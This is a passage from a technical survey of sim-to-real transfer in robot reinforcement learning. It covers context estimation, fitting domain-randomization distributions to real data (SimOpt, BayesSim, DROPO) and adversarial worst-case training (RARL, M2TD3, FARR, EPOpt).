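The results of rapid motor adaptation suggest that estimating physical parameters directly is a poor use of memory. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, tested this on a real robot. They call the hidden parameters the context, and a policy that receives an estimate of them context-aware. They trained the estimator in three ways:

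- to reproduce the true parameters from the simulator,
- to produce numbers that help another network predict the next state,
- to produce numbers that improve the policy's own training objective.

A Franka Emika Panda arm had to push a box to within three centimetres of a target. The researchers trained three policies per method and tested each policy five times on every combination of three table surfaces and four differently filled boxes, for a total of 60 attempts per policy. In a second experiment, they also moved the centre of mass by filling the boxes unevenly. The table shows average success rates on the real arm.

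| Training of the estimator | Evenly filled boxes | Unevenly filled boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No estimator (plain randomization) | 69% | 32% |
| True parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Prediction of the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Policy's training objective | 78% | 31% |

Only the estimator trained on prediction was clearly better with the unevenly filled boxes. Estimating the true parameters barely helped in either experiment, which agrees with Kumar's simulations. The three policies trained with that method averaged 31 percent, but their results varied widely. One never learned the task even in simulation, while the best reached 63 percent, the highest rate of any policy.

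Iannotta and colleagues state in their abstract that context-aware policies did better than plain randomization in all settings, but their results don't fully support this. With the unevenly filled boxes, plain randomization had a higher average return (−541) than the estimator trained on true parameters (−570) or the one trained on the policy's objective (−592). Three training runs per method are also too few to rank the methods with confidence.

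Iannotta and colleagues tested in simulation how the estimator should combine its observations, using a pendulum with unknown gravity, length and mass that the policy had to swing up and balance. Plain randomization had an average return of −575, compared with −384 for a policy that received the true values. A transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each past observation, reached −382 when trained on the policy's objective. An estimator that weighted all observations equally reached only −511. Using more observations usually didn't help and sometimes made performance slightly worse. They think this is because the policy has to act on incomplete information for longer at the start of an episode. They leave a comparison between their estimators and a recurrent policy to future work.

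### Transformers with longer histories

The half-second window in rapid motor adaptation is long enough to detect a slipping foot, but if a robot slips on ice and then stands still for a second, the window no longer contains any evidence of the ice. A longer history can keep that evidence, but it requires more computation for each action.

*LocoFormer* (2025) uses long histories to control many kinds of robot with a single policy. The policy trains in simulation with varied robot bodies as well as varied dynamics, so it has to infer from the robot's movements what kind of machine it is controlling. This extends implicit adaptation from a few uncertain parameters to the robot's whole body. The paper reports that the policy controlled a variety of real legged and wheeled robots and used the long history to improve its performance.

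*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a paper on legged robots, argues that both rapid motor adaptation and the newer transformers learn correlations between the history and privileged information without learning to predict how the robot will move. The paper instead uses a learned model of the dynamics to adapt a trained policy to a particular target, which may lie outside the original training distribution. The criticism fits the adaptation module in Kumar's design, which is trained only to match the encoder's output. It applies less to the Iannotta estimator that was trained to help predict the next state, which did best with the unevenly filled boxes.

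## Fitting the training distribution to data from the real machine

A policy with memory infers some of a machine's properties while running, but engineers can also estimate some of them before training. In system identification, they record how the real machine moves and search for simulator parameters that reproduce the recordings. This usually produces a point estimate, a single value for each parameter. Several newer methods instead fit a training distribution, so that the policy trains in varied simulators that all resemble the real machine. ADR and similar methods, by contrast, widen their parameter ranges without real data.

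### Three measurements of friction

Suppose a block starts at 1 metre per second and slides for 0.1 seconds. Friction reduces its speed to

$$v' = v - \mu g t$$

In three trials, the final speed is 0.51, 0.47 and 0.53 metres per second, so the estimates of the friction coefficient μ are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.48. The point estimate is their mean, 0.51. Their standard deviation is about 0.03, so about 95 percent of draws from a normal distribution with this mean and spread fall between 0.44 and 0.57.

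Without measurements, an engineer might have chosen a range from 0.2 to 1.0, which is more than six times as wide as the fitted range. A policy that has to move the block exactly one metre with a single shove could then miss by up to 67 centimetres, compared with at most about 12 centimetres for the fitted range.

The spread of 0.03 could come from the table or from the speed sensor. If some parts of the table are rougher than others, the policy should train with varied friction. If the table is uniform and the sensor is typically off by 0.03 metres per second, the friction coefficient has a single true value, and more measurements would give a more precise estimate of it. Three trials are also too few to establish the spread. If the values are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.20, and the upper figure is nearly as large as the standard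 deviation of the hand-set range.

### SimOpt: alternating between robot and simulator

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced SimOpt, which refits the distribution each time it has trained a new policy:

1. It trains a policy on the current training distribution.
2. The real robot runs this policy three times, while cameras and joint sensors record the movements.
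3. The program runs the same policy in 9,600 simulators drawn from the distribution and measures how far each simulated movement differs from the real ones.
4. It shifts the distribution towards the parameters that gave the smallest differences.

The program repeats the last two steps several times with the same real recordings before it trains the next policy. Each shift solves

$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}} \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\left[D(\tau_\xi, \tau_{\text{real}})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}\left(p_{\phi_{i+1}} \,\|\, p_{\phi_i}\right) \le \epsilon$$

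*D* is a weighted distance between the simulated and real recordings. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The limit ε keeps the new distribution close to the one the policy was trained on, because the policy might behave erratically in very different simulators.

SimOpt doesn't need measurements of everything in the scene. In one task, a two-armed ABB YuMi robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a tilted hole. The cameras tracked the peg but not the shape of the rope. The first policy missed the hole, but after two rounds, which used only six recorded attempts in total, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In the other task, a Franka Panda arm had to open a drawer. At first it pushed so hard against the handle that its gripper came open, but after one round it succeeded in all 20 trials.

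These trials compare successive policies from the same procedure. Chebotar and colleagues give no success rate for the earlier policies, and they didn't test carefully hand-tuned ranges on the same robots.

A simulated version of the drawer task shows why moving a distribution can work better than widening it. The policy learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's sideways position varied with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, but at 10 centimetres it learned only to reach the handle. Chebotar and colleagues then moved the target cabinet by 15 centimetres. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution and moved it to the new position in three rounds, without the policy having to learn every position in between at once. A shift of 22 centimetres took five rounds.

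### BayesSim: a distribution from Bayes' rule

SimOpt describes the parameters with a single Gaussian distribution, which has only one peak. But a recording might fit either a heavy drawer with little friction or a light one with a lot of friction, and fit nothing in between. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, therefore estimate a more flexible distribution, the posterior, which combines earlier knowledge with the real recording $x_r$:

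$$p(\xi \mid x_r) \propto p(x_r \mid \xi)\,p(\xi)$$

The prior $p(\xi)$ can be an ordinary hand-set range. The probability of the recording for given parameters, $p(x_r \mid \xi)$, is difficult to compute because a simulator produces movements without calculating how probable they are.

An older method draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator with them, and keeps those whose results are close to the recording. In the block example, it accepts about 2.5 percent of friction values drawn from 0.2 to 1.0 if the simulated speed must be within 0.01 metres per second of 0.51. If five independent parameters each had to match their own measurement this closely, it would accept only about one draw in 100 million.

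BayesSim avoids this waste by learning from every draw. It runs many simulators with known parameters and trains a network *q* to work backwards from each simulated movement $x_n$ to the parameters $\xi_n$ that produced it:

$$\max_q \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log q(\xi_n \mid x_n)$$

The network outputs a mixture of Gaussians, so the posterior can have several peaks. After training, the network takes the real recording as input and returns the posterior, from which the program draws simulators for training the policy.

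Ramos and colleagues report that policies trained on the posterior were more robust and easier to train than policies trained on the uniform prior. In their manipulation tasks, a simulated Fetch arm pushed or slid an object, so the results don't show that the policies transfer to a real arm.

The method requires the controller that produced the real recording, because the same controller must generate the simulated training movements. This makes the method awkward to use with human demonstrations. The network's output may also be unreliable if the real machine moves in a way that no simulator setting can reproduce, because the input is then unlike anything in the training data.

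### DROPO: fitting to existing recordings

Online methods, such as SimOpt, run new policies on the robot during the fit, while offline methods use only existing recordings. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (2022) compares the two. Offline fitting is safer because it doesn't require running a half-tuned policy on expensive hardware.

Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, developed an offline method that doesn't need the original controller. A person can guide the arm by hand, or the robot can run an old policy for a different task. The program takes each recorded state, sets the simulator to it, and replays the next few recorded actions with many different parameter draws. This gives a cloud of predicted states with mean $\bar{s}$ and covariance Σ. The program then calculates how well the cloud explains the state *s* that the real robot reached:

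$$\log L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\det\Sigma + (s-\bar{s})^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar{s})\right] + \text{constant}$$

The last term becomes large if the cloud is so narrow that real states fall far outside it, and log det Σ becomes large if the cloud is too wide. The search adjusts the mean and spread of each parameter to maximize the total over all recorded steps.

An earlier offline method, DROID, minimizes the squared distance between simulated and real movements, which eliminates the spread. For the block, if the simulated friction has a standard deviation *s*, the average squared error in speed is

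$$\left(\bar{v}_{\text{sim}} - v_{\text{real}}\right)^2 + (gt)^2 s^2$$

Any spread increases this error, so the best fit has *s* = 0. SimOpt also minimizes an average distance, so its distribution tends to narrow too, although its limit on each shift slows this.

To separate real variation from sensor noise, DROPO adds a number ε to the predicted variance to account for the noise. For the three block measurements, the most likely friction spread is 0.025 when ε is zero, slightly lower than the 0.03 above because maximum likelihood divides by three instead of two. If ε is set for a sensor error of 2 centimetres per second, the spread falls to 0.015, and for an error of 2.5 or more it falls to zero. A small ε therefore makes DROPO attribute noise to varying physics, while a large one reduces it to ordinary system identification. Tiboni and colleagues recommend raising ε until the mean squared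 error of the simulated movements stops falling noticeably.

In a simulated test with a one-legged hopping robot, DROPO recovered four masses almost exactly from eight seconds of movement. When the researchers varied three of the masses during the recording, DROPO also recovered their spread, while DROID's estimates remained too narrow.

In DROPO's test on real hardware, a KUKA arm with a hockey stick had to hit a puck so that it stopped at a target on a whiteboard. The researchers recorded five random strokes of 7.5 seconds each and used them to fit distributions over 18 parameters. Policies trained on these distributions brought the puck significantly closer to the target than policies trained on uniform ranges. However, the researchers had drawn the uniform ranges at random from a broad search space, so the test doesn't show that DROPO would beat ranges tuned by an expert.

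DROPO and DROID did about equally well. Tiboni and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which the arm makes one stroke and can't correct it. Another possible reason is that DROPO's fitted standard deviations for friction were below 0.0005, so both methods had practically produced point estimates. The experiment therefore supports accurate calibration but provides little evidence on whether a fitted spread helps.

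### Searching for the highest real return

SimOpt, BayesSim and DROPO all try to reproduce the machine's movements. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, consider this only a substitute for the actual goal, a high return on the real machine. They search for the training distribution whose policy performs best there:

$$\max_\phi J_{M_r}\left(\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}\right), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[J_\xi(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

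The formula on the right is ordinary domain randomization. The one on the left chooses among its results.

A less accurate distribution can produce a better controller. Suppose a real block falls off the table if it slides too far, but the simulator has no table edge. Training on simulated tables slightly more slippery than the real one teaches the controller to shove the block more gently, so it falls less often. A method that matches simulated movements to real ones would correct the friction and lose this advantage.

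Vuong and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which tests several candidate distributions, keeps the best and draws the next candidates near them. They transferred controllers for simulated hopping and walking robots from the physics engine DART to MuJoCo, which stood in for the real world. Over five runs, the optimized distributions raised the average return by 102 percent for the hopper and 80 percent for the walker. The smallest gains were 28 and 19 percent.

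This comparison used a weak starting point, because the initial distribution had a variance of one for every parameter, whether it was a mass, a damping coefficient or gravity. The experiment shows that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but it does not show that the search beats careful tuning. Vuong and colleagues did not test a real robot.

The search also takes a lot of computation and robot time, because each candidate distribution requires a newly trained policy and a test on the target machine. It uses only the return from each test, whereas SimOpt or DROPO could use hundreds of measurements from a recording of the same trial. In 2020, Muratore and colleagues tried to reduce the number of tests with BayRn (Bayesian domain randomization). It fits a statistical model that predicts the real return of untested distributions, with an uncertainty for each prediction, and then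 tests a distribution whose predicted return or uncertainty is high. Their experiments included real robots. The method still requires someone to supervise the hardware while unproven policies run on it.

### What theory guarantees for offline fitting

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, analysed fits of the DROPO type. They represent the training distribution as a Gaussian with mean *m* and covariance Σ, fitted to *N* recorded transitions, where a transition is a state, an action and the next state. They proved that the fit is consistent, meaning that with more and more data it approaches the true parameters $\xi^*$:

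$$(m_N, \Sigma_N) \to (\xi^*, 0) \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

The proof requires several conditions:

- Some setting of the simulator reproduces the real machine exactly.
- The recorded transitions are independent and include the full state.
- The search covers a bounded range, and the simulator's predictions change continuously with its parameters.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution.
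- Only the distribution concentrated at $\xi^*$ predicts the real machine's behaviour correctly. This is the identifiability condition.

Under these conditions, the probability of a large error falls to zero. With a further smoothness condition, the fit converges almost surely, meaning it eventually stays close to the true values with probability one. The theorems don't give the number of recordings a particular robot needs. Independence is a strong assumption, because successive moments of one movement depend on each other.

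If the simulator can reproduce the machine exactly and there is enough varied data, the fitted distribution narrows to a single set of parameter values, and training in that one well-calibrated simulator is enough. Randomization is useful only because real projects have limited data and imperfect simulators.

The first version of the paper also compares offline fitting with uniform randomization. In Chen's proof, an average loss of at most *C* over *M* equally likely simulators became a bound of *MC* in the real one. If a fitted distribution gives the real simulator a probability of at least α, the same argument yields

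$$\text{Gap}(\pi) \le \frac{C}{\alpha}$$

With 100 simulators and α = 0.5, the bound falls from 100*C* to 2*C*. In general, the improvement is up to a factor of order *M*. Fickinger and colleagues give these bounds for large *M* and long episodes of *H* steps:

| Simulators | Uniform randomization | Fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | $O(M^3\log(MH))$ | $O(M^2\log(MH))$ |
| Possibly very similar | $O(\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)})$ | $O(\sqrt{MH\log(MH)})$ |

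The revised version no longer includes this comparison. Even where the comparison holds, it is between upper limits, so it doesn't prove that a particular policy will lose less. It also assumes that the fit has put substantial probability on the right simulator, which is the difficult part.

With limited data, the fitted spread can shrink to almost nothing while the mean is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues propose E-DROPO, which adds an entropy bonus to favour wider distributions. They tested it on a simulated Panda arm with four unknown masses. With 20 recordings, the overall error in the estimated masses was 1.44 kilograms for E-DROPO and 6.19 for DROPO. With 40 recordings, the errors were 2.28 and 3.35. E-DROPO's error increased with more data, which suggests that chance played a considerable part. The comparison covers only the estimated masses, not the performance of policies trained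 with them.

### Parameters that the data can't separate

The identifiability condition fails easily. Suppose the table might have a slight slope. For an uphill slope of α radians, the block's speed after a time *t* is approximately

$$v' = v - (\mu + \alpha)\,g t$$

If the data give a sum of 0.52 for friction plus slope, the friction could be 0.52 on a level table or 0.50 on a slope of 0.02 radians, about one degree. Repeating the same shove a thousand times wouldn't separate the two, but shoving the block in the opposite direction would, because the slope then offsets some of the friction. If that shove gives a difference of 0.48, the friction must be 0.50 and the slope 0.02.

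Chebotar and colleagues saw a similar ambiguity in the YuMi's joints. More damping could offset too much compliance, or give, so the fitted values were correlated. SimOpt can keep such a correlation because it fits a full covariance matrix, but DROPO fits each parameter's spread separately. In the slope example, independent draws could combine high friction with a steep uphill slope, even though the recordings rule out that combination.

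Some parameters don't affect the recorded movement. The block's mass cancels out of the equation for sliding, so no number of free slides can reveal it. Tiboni and colleagues similarly point out that a demonstration can't reveal the friction of an object that never moves.

A fitted value that stays near its initial guess isn't necessarily correct. In the peg task, SimOpt changed the rope's density only from 2,500 to 2,500.12, but the initial standard deviation was about 2.8, so SimOpt was unlikely to try a very different density.

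### Recordings that miss the task's movements

The robot may later move in ways that the recordings don't cover. Slow pushes, for instance, can determine sliding friction but not the air resistance that matters at high speed. Fickinger and colleagues prove that when the data cover only some situations, the fit still approaches the set of distributions that best explain those situations. Distributions in this set can make very different predictions in other situations, and the data can't determine which one is right.

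Online methods partly avoid this problem because each new policy produces recordings of its own movements. The first policy for the peg task missed the hole, but its attempts still showed how the rope swung during the relevant movement. With offline methods, someone has to plan recordings that include the speeds, loads and contacts of the later task. The recordings do not have to show the task itself, because they are used to fit the simulator, not to train the policy.

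### Fitted values that absorb missing effects

When a simulator contains an error that the fit can't correct, other parameters may take on wrong values to compensate. Tiboni and colleagues demonstrated this by making their simulated hopping robot's torso one kilogram too light and allowing the methods to adjust only the other three masses. The table gives the fitted means in kilograms, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

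| | Torso | Second part | Third part | Fourth part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True masses | 3.53 | 3.93 | 2.71 | 5.09 |
| DROPO | 2.53 (fixed) | 4.71 ± 0.67 | 3.18 ± 0.21 | 4.39 ± 0.83 |
| DROID | 2.53 (fixed) | 4.02 ± 0.00 | 3.59 ± 0.00 | 4.85 ± 0.00 |
| BayesSim | 2.53 (fixed) | 3.49 ± 1.58 | 2.90 ± 1.47 | 4.60 ± 1.54 |

In DROPO's fit, the three adjustable parts together were 0.54 kilograms too heavy, which compensated for about half of the missing kilogram. The individual masses also became less accurate. DROPO added spread because no single set of masses could reproduce all the recorded movements.

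This spread helped when the researchers trained policies on each distribution and tested them on the robot with the correct masses, with three training runs per method. DROPO's policies earned nearly as high a return as policies trained with those masses, while DROID's and BayesSim's did much worse. BayesSim's wide distributions led to slow, cautious hopping, and DROID's single setting produced policies that worked well only in the simulator they had trained in. Some of the randomly chosen uniform ranges also gave good results, so an engineer might have found a suitable range by trial and error.

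This compensation is reliable only for movements similar to the recorded ones. A mass in the torso and a mass in the foot may have the same effect on a slow hop but different effects when the leg swings quickly.

Fickinger and colleagues also have a theorem for simulators that can't reproduce reality exactly:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \text{Gap}_{\text{fit}}(\pi) + 4H^2\Delta$$

Δ is the largest difference between the real and the fitted probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an episode of 1,000 steps with at most one point per step, the bound improves on the trivial limit of 1,000 points only if Δ is below 0.00025. For a simulator without noise, even a tiny error in the predicted position gives Δ = 1, so the theorem guarantees little in practice. It does show that an accurate fit matters more in long episodes.

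### Adding the missing physics

Instead of letting other parameters compensate for a missing effect, engineers can add the effect to the simulator. Motor delay is a good example. If a joint controller receives the angle error *e* and the joint speed $\dot{q}$ with a delay of δ seconds, and the target angle is fixed, its torque during a slow movement is approximately

$$\tau \approx k_p e - (k_d - k_p\delta)\,\dot{q}$$

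The delay looks like reduced damping. With a stiffness of 40 and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the damping appears to be 0.4 lower. A fit without a delay parameter would probably produce this lower value, which works for slow movements but fails when the speed changes quickly.

A learned actuator model can represent the delay directly. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the ANYmal's motors. The network predicts the torque from recent angle errors and joint speeds:

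$$\hat{\tau}_t = f_w(e_t, e_{t-1}, e_{t-2}, \dot{q}_t, \dot{q}_{t-1}, \dot{q}_{t-2})$$

Engineers record the real motors' angles, speeds and torques, and train a neural network to reproduce the torques. The simulator then uses the network in place of its ideal motors, but still calculates the body's motion and the contacts with the ground. Because the input includes past values, the network can learn delays without anyone writing an equation for them.

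Lee's ANYmal, which crossed mud and rubble, was trained in simulation with a neural network that modeled its motors. Tan's team had achieved something similar for the Minitaur with a conventional motor equation and a measured delay, so a learned model isn't always necessary. It is most useful when a motor contains gears, springs or electronics that are hard to describe with equations. However, the robot must be able to measure or estimate its torques, and the network may be unreliable at loads and speeds missing from its data.

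ASAP (2025), developed for humanoids, corrects the simulator's response to the whole action. Swift, the racing drone, had used residual models that add an error term to the simulated motion. ASAP adds a learned correction to the command instead:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\left(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta a(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

The real robot first runs a policy trained in the ordinary simulator, and the researchers record its movements. They then train Δ*a*, a correction to the commands, so that the simulated robot follows the recordings, and continue training the policy in this corrected simulator. The real robot runs the policy without the correction because its motors already have the behaviour that Δ*a* reproduces.

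If a real ankle motor is weaker than the simulated one, for example, Δ*a* can reduce the simulated ankle's commands, and the policy then learns to command more movement. Because the correction acts through the motors, the simulator's own rules for contacts and balance still apply. For the same reason, ASAP can't reproduce every error. It can't imitate a sideways gust of wind while the robot is in the air, because motors inside the robot can't change the path of its centre of mass.

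### Whether legged robots need less randomization after calibration

Results from legged robots are still inconclusive. ASAP's advantage over system identification on the G1 humanoid suggests that the simulator lacked effects that better parameter values alone couldn't supply. But that advantage was in agility, which doesn't measure how much randomization a policy needs.

Knowing more about a real robot can also lead researchers to randomize more, as in *HuMBLE* after they noticed the sticking ankle. Xie's Laikago walked without randomized physics, but its mass was well known and its delay was short, so randomization had little uncertainty left to cover on flat ground.

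Calibration can narrow the ranges for a robot's own masses, motors and delays, but it can't determine the friction of ground the robot hasn't yet walked on. To measure how much calibration reduces the need for randomization, researchers would have to train policies for the same robot before and after calibration, and find the narrowest ranges that still let it walk reliably in each case.

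## Training against a worst-case adversary instead

Engineers can't use calibration to predict how slippery the next floor will be, and a robot whose policy has a high average return may still fall on some floors. Worst-case training, part of robust reinforcement learning, instead maximizes the policy's lowest return.

### The max-min objective

Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the expected return of a policy with weights θ in a simulator with parameters ξ. The formula on the left is the average-return objective as Muratore and colleagues define it, and the one on the right is the max-min objective:

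$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \qquad\qquad \max_\theta\ \min_{\xi\in\Omega} J(\theta,\xi)$$

The uncertainty set Ω contains all the parameter values the policy should be able to handle. The max-min objective requires only this set, not a probability distribution over it.

The following table gives invented returns for three policies at five friction values.

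| Policy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Mean | Lowest | Mean of worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 75 | 10 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 45 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 66 | 45 | 55 |

A has the highest mean return, B has the highest minimum return, and C has the highest mean over its two worst values. A suits a robot that works on mostly dry floors and can tolerate an occasional fall. B has the best guarantee, since it earns 50 whichever of these friction values is the real one. But the max-min objective depends only on the lowest return, so it would still rank B first if C earned 1,000 on the four floors other than its worst.

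*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one controller for many mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly. A controller that works well on average can still fail on some customers' arms.

The minimum is hard to find. Ten values for each of three parameters give 1,000 simulators, and each additional parameter multiplies that number by ten. Practical algorithms therefore search for bad cases during training.

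### A second policy that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) avoids listing parameters by treating simulator errors as extra forces, as random force injection does. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory about designing controllers for the worst possible disturbance.

Their method, RARL, trains two policies. The protagonist μ controls the robot, and the adversary ν applies forces to it. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, which makes this a zero-sum game:

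$$\max_\mu \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t^{\mu}, a_t^{\nu})\right]$$

Training alternates between the two:

1. The program runs both policies together and updates only the protagonist, which learns to withstand the current adversary.
2. It then runs them together again and updates only the adversary, which learns to exploit the protagonist's remaining weaknesses.
3. It repeats both steps many times.

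The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could otherwise overfit to one fixed pattern of pushes. Engineers decide where the adversary can push and how hard. In Pinto's simulated tasks, the adversary pushed on both feet of a two-legged walker and on the foot of a one-legged hopper.

The adversary learned pushes that made physical sense. In one task, the protagonist had to balance a pole on a cart. If the cart stood still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. If the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more and could run out of room. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have saved the pole by slowing down.

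Pinto and colleagues report that the resulting policies coped better with changed masses and friction than policies trained without an adversary. They tested only in simulation and didn't compare RARL with domain randomization. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys later work, including adversaries that alter the robot's observations instead of its physics.

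### Why the alternating game can be unstable

Tanabe and colleagues show the problem with a game between two numbers. The protagonist chooses *x* to maximize the following function, and the adversary chooses *y* to minimize it:

$$f(x,y) = y^2 - x^2 + \alpha xy$$

The game is in balance at *x* = *y* = 0, where neither side can gain by changing its number alone. If the two sides take turns choosing their best replies, the protagonist sets *x* = α*y*/2 and the adversary sets *y* = −α*x*/2. With α = 3 and a start at *y* = 1, the choices are *x* = 1.5, *y* = −2.25, *x* = −3.38 and *y* = 5.06. Their magnitudes keep growing for any α above 2. A robot might similarly learn to lean hard to the right against pushes from that side, and fall as soon as the adversary switches to the left.

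Small simultaneous steps can prevent this. If each side moves by a tenth of its gradient, the distance to the balance point shrinks by about 15 percent per step, even with α = 3.

RARL usually stops each phase before either side has found its best response to the other. Tanabe and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the problem, but each policy still trains against an opponent that keeps changing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites a finding that RARL can be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory. It also cites a more general difficulty: with neural networks, the objective is usually neither concave for the protagonist nor convex for the adversary, so even small steps are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

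### M2TD3: searching for the worst parameters by gradient

Tanabe and colleagues' own algorithm, M2TD3, looks for the worst simulator parameters instead of the worst forces. It extends TD3, a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic, the network that predicts returns. In M2TD3, the critic $Q(s,a,\xi)$ also receives the simulator parameters, so it can predict how the return would change if, say, friction were lower. Training repeats these steps:

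1. The program draws parameters for an episode, runs the policy and stores each step together with the parameters.
2. It trains the critic on a random sample of stored steps.
3. It uses the critic to estimate *J*, the policy's return under the suspected worst parameters $\hat\xi$. It then changes the policy to raise this estimate and changes $\hat\xi$ to lower it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda_\theta \nabla_\theta J(\theta,\hat\xi), \qquad \hat\xi \leftarrow \hat\xi - \lambda_\xi \nabla_{\hat\xi} J(\theta,\hat\xi)$$

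If the critic predicts a lower return on slippery floors, the second update moves $\hat\xi$ towards lower friction. As in ordinary domain randomization, the policy itself never receives the parameters.

A single candidate for $\hat\xi$ could get stuck. For example, a policy might do badly on both very slippery and very rough floors, and while the search stays at the slippery end, the policy could get worse on rough floors unnoticed. M2TD3 therefore keeps several candidates and trains the policy against whichever is currently worst. It replaces a candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. In a pendulum task, the lowest return averaged 822 with five candidates and 577 with one.

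The critic must also be accurate across the whole uncertainty set, or it will point to the wrong parameters. Training therefore starts by sampling parameters uniformly and later samples mostly near the candidates. In most of the 19 simulated tasks, M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that it did worse in some of the others because optimizing a worst case is less stable than optimizing an average.

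### When the adversary is too strong

Suppose the friction table had a sixth column for a floor so slippery that every policy earns zero. All three policies would then have the same lowest return, so the max-min objective would rank them equally. An adversary that can select this floor will always do so, and the protagonist will learn little because its return is zero whatever it does. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from finishing its task.

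If failing scores lower than doing nothing, the policy may also become overly cautious. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. The robot doesn't know where the bowl is and can only decide whether to try. Suppose it earns two points for a bowl in the left cabinet and one for a bowl in the middle, loses a point if it fails, and gets nothing if it doesn't try. The adversary hides the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try, even if nobody would put the bowl there in practice.

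An adversary can also be too strong because it changes the physics during an episode. In the earlier example, the policy tests a table with a gentle shove before sending a block one metre. If friction is 0.7 during the test and the adversary then lowers it to 0.3, the block slides 2.33 metres. The policy would do better to ignore the test and use a compromise shove, which misses by at most 40 centimetres. But on a real table with constant friction, ignoring the test wastes useful information. Tanabe and colleagues considered M3DDPG, an earlier algorithm, too conservative for a similar reason. It assumes the worst parameters afresh at every step, whereas the parameters in their tasks stayed fixed for each episode.

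### Ruling out impossible environments

Engineers can limit a single force by hand, but this becomes impractical when the adversary controls many parameters or the layout of a whole warehouse. Lanier and colleagues' method, FARR, lets the adversary choose impossible settings but penalizes it heavily for doing so. A setting is feasible if a policy trained specifically for it could earn at least λ. The protagonist's payoff in the game becomes

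$$U(\pi,\xi) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\xi) < \lambda \\ J(\pi,\xi) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*C* is a large positive number, and the adversary loses whatever the protagonist gains. With λ = 1, the locked cabinet is infeasible because no policy can earn more than zero there. The adversary's best option is therefore to hide the bowl in the middle cabinet, and the robot learns to try to retrieve it.

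The engineer still has to choose λ. If 50 is the best possible return at a friction of 0.2 in the table above, setting λ to 60 excludes that floor. Policy A then has the highest worst-case return, 80, but it would get only 10 if the real robot walked on that floor. FARR also has to estimate the best achievable return in the settings it considers, which requires extra training. Lanier and colleagues tested it in a grid world and three simulated control tasks, where they could calculate which settings were feasible.

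Another way to discount impossible settings is to minimize regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's return. If the best return at each friction value is the highest one in the table, the largest regret is 40 for A, 50 for B and 25 for C, so C is the best policy by this criterion. An impossible floor adds no regret because no policy could do better there. Lanier and colleagues object that regret highlights the settings where better behaviour would help most, which aren't always the hardest ones.

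### Training on the worst fraction

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, use a compromise between the average and the minimum. They maximize the average return over only the worst fraction ε of simulators, a measure known as conditional value at risk:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\ \middle|\ J(\theta,\xi)\le Q_\varepsilon\right]$$

$Q_\varepsilon$ is the return below which a fraction ε of returns fall. The objective is ordinary domain randomization when ε = 1 and approaches the max-min objective as ε approaches zero. In the friction table, ε = 0.4 covers the worst two values, and C scores highest. At ε = 0.6, A and C tie with a mean of 60.

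EPOpt needs no second policy. In each iteration, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew 240 simulators and ran the policy once in each. With ε = 0.1, they updated the policy using only the 24 runs with the lowest returns. They began training with ε = 1, which uses every run, because a policy that learns only from its worst runs may never discover good behaviour. In a simulated hopping task, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduced the average return by five percent but roughly doubled the tenth-percentile return.

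However, this method discards nine tenths of the runs, and some of those it keeps may be bad only because of an unlucky starting position. If a tenth of the simulators model physically impossible conditions, they can make up the entire training sample.

### Pessimism about safety only

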